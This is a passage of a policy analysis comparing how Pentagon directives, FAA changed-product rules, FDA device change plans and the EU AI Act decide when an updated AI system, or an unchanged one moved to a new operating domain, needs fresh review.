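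It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. A 13 August copy of *DoW Directives*, the Department of War's official index, still listed the January 2023 version, but the update was not due for another three weeks. No replacement was publicly apparent by early December, though one may exist. It is therefore also unclear whether the clause on changed environments has survived.

The White House memorandum gives no clear sign either way, since it names no clause to keep or remove. It tells agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to make AI systems available for multiple missions where possible, which could favour reusing a system with less review. But it also requires testing and validation, and says agencies should choose AI optimised for its intended use. It clearly addresses new versions by requiring contracts or other measures to prevent companies from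 materially modifying, without the government's knowledge and approval, an AI system that forces depend on.

The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". That is a demanding goal for a learned model. A safer reading is that testers should try the system outside its intended conditions before anyone relies on it there. If officials instead treated robustness as a property that a system either has or lacks, they might conclude that a robust system needs no fresh test in a new place.

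A later Pentagon memo, signed by Defense Secretary Hegseth on 28 September, limits repeated reviews of equipment for stopping drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, officials must use existing test results and approvals to speed up decisions for commanders who face the same threat, and can give interim approval when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. The department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that the services may not review a weapon's safety twice for the same "system, configuration and use case" unless a material change brings a new danger.

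This avoids wasteful repetition, and a new use case would still allow a new review. But it is hard to decide what counts as a new use case. Suppose a gun that shoots down drones moves from a remote desert base to a base beside a town. The threat and the equipment are the same, but rounds that miss could now land on houses. Engineers found the same hazard when they moved Phalanx ashore. If officials define the use case as "defending a base against small drones", they may treat the old review as sufficient, although they could still count the houses as a material change.

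The Pentagon also appears to have trouble with the monitoring that would detect such changes. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials did not know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the division that helps staff to follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

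### Changed aircraft

Section 21.101 of the US federal aviation regulations mainly determines which safety standards a changed aircraft design must meet. A manufacturer must normally show that the change, and every area it affects, complies with the standards in force on the date it applies for approval. The manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that an area is unaffected, or that meeting the newer standard would be impractical or add little to safety.

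A change is automatically significant if it does not keep the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The second condition could apply to an AI system that moves into a new domain, because its approval rests on assumptions about what it will meet. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier relevant changes to the design. This requirement was already in place when the FAA reviewed the 737 MAX, but investigators found that the process had not provided an adequate cumulative view of the changes.

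An airline that flies an unchanged aircraft somewhere new does not trigger this rule, though other rules limit where it can go. An aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design, includes operating limitations such as maximum altitude, which pilots must obey. To widen those limits, the manufacturer must apply to change the certificate. A new route within the existing limits needs no new approval of the design, even if the weather or traffic is unlike that on the old routes.

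The FAA decides whether a change is significant, but it relies on the manufacturer's description of the change and often delegates parts of the work to the manufacturer's staff. Boeing's account of MCAS shows how much can depend on that description.

In its 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance, the FAA says it wants to introduce AI gradually and use experience from lower-risk applications to decide on more critical ones. It also distinguishes systems that stay fixed after training from those that continue to learn in service. Fixed systems suit existing approval methods better because each improvement is a new version that engineers can test before installing it.

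The roadmap's incremental approach applies to new operating domains as well as new versions, although it is sometimes cited as support for releasing versions. A company could also move an existing model in steps into more dangerous domains, using it first to plan maintenance and later to advise pilots. The FAA prefers small steps with evidence from each, whichever way a company extends its system. The roadmap sets out principles and plans, so it does not bind manufacturers as section 21.101 does.

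### Medical devices with planned changes

Under US rules, a manufacturer whose device was cleared through the 510(k) procedure needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which could include retraining a diagnostic model. It also needs one for a major change in intended use, which could include selling the same model for a different disease. The manufacturer first decides whether its change meets either test, but the FDA can later disagree.

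Developers who retrain often would have to make that decision repeatedly. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for a plan with three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the model to accept images from another scanner.
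- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.

Under the plan, the manufacturer can release a later change without a new submission, but only if the change follows the plan and the new version passes its tests. The plan makes the third premise, that each step is small enough for testers to find its faults, more realistic, because the manufacturer commits to a test before it has a new version to defend.

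Congress also dealt with one source of gradual decline. When another company compares its device with one that has such a plan, it must use the version that the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. This fixes the baseline, but it does not prevent the chains of comparisons that link devices for bone fractures to devices for breast cancer.

A plan can cover a modest widening of the operating domain, such as the new scanner, but the device has to stay within its intended use. The rule has little effect when an unchanged device is used on different patients. If a hospital with older patients buys a program for detecting eye disease, the program needs no new clearance as long as its approved use includes those patients, even though more of their photographs may be ungradable. Doctors can also generally use a device for purposes the FDA has not approved, because Congress left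 medical practice largely outside the agency's control.

### The EU AI Act

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" will need a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count, which is similar to the FDA's change plans.

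The Act excludes military systems and leaves most rules for cars and aircraft to separate legislation. AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, which the Act classes as high-risk, is therefore a better example than the pedestrian detector. Suppose a provider has assessed such a system for dry weather, and a city starts using it in snow. The Act defines intended purpose to include "the specific context and conditions of use", so if the instructions limit the system to dry weather, the provider would change the system's intended purpose by offering it for snow.

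The definition begins with "a change to an AI system", and a provider could argue that using the same software in snow doesn't change the system. Recital 128, which explains the law's purpose but is not binding, supports the opposite reading. Under it, a system should count as new when its intended purpose changes, and this is listed separately from technical changes. A city that decides on its own to ignore the instructions would also break its duty to follow them. Under Article 25, a user who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider.

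These protections are weaker if the provider describes the intended purpose broadly. If the purpose given in the original documents is only "for managing urban traffic", the city can use the system in snow without changing its purpose. The provider also first judges whether a change is substantial, and for traffic systems it can carry out the assessment itself. Authorities can intervene later if they disagree.

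### Which changes the rules cover

The four sets of rules differ most in how they treat an existing system in a new domain:

| Rule | What triggers fresh approval | New version in the same domain | Unchanged system in a new domain | Who judges the change first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Substantially different algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures, outside the earlier approval | Yes, if the algorithms differ enough and no exemption applies | Unclear, because the clause refers to modified versions; duties on use and monitoring still apply | The service that wants the weapon |
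| US changed-product rule | Any change to the certified design needs approval; a significant one must generally meet current standards | Yes, though older standards may apply | Not within existing operating limits; wider limits need a changed certificate | The manufacturer proposes and the FAA decides |
| FDA 510(k) rules and change plans | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use, unless an approved plan covers it | Yes, unless it follows the plan | Yes, if the manufacturer changes the intended use; no, if the approved use already includes the new patients | The manufacturer |
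| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or modifies the intended purpose | Yes, if it affects compliance | Probably, if the new conditions fall outside the stated purpose | The provider |

The table partly supports the second premise, that a release prompts re-evaluation while moving an unchanged system may not. Each set of rules can require a review of a new version. They cover moving an unchanged system only if the original approval described its use narrowly enough to exclude the new domain, or if someone treats the move as a modification.

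Under the FDA's change plans, manufacturers can release some new versions of a device without a fresh submission. A new version can therefore reach users with less outside scrutiny than a proposal to sell an old device for a new purpose would receive. Directive 3000.09 also exempts whole classes of weapon from senior review.

Under all four, the organisation that wants the change plays a large part in deciding or describing how big it is. That organisation usually knows the system best, but it also has the most to gain from calling the change small. Limits written down in advance make that harder to do. If the detector's approval covers "city streets", the company can argue in December that snow is nothing new. That argument would be much harder to make if the approval covered dry roads at up to 25 mph, with a tested detection distance of 20 metres.
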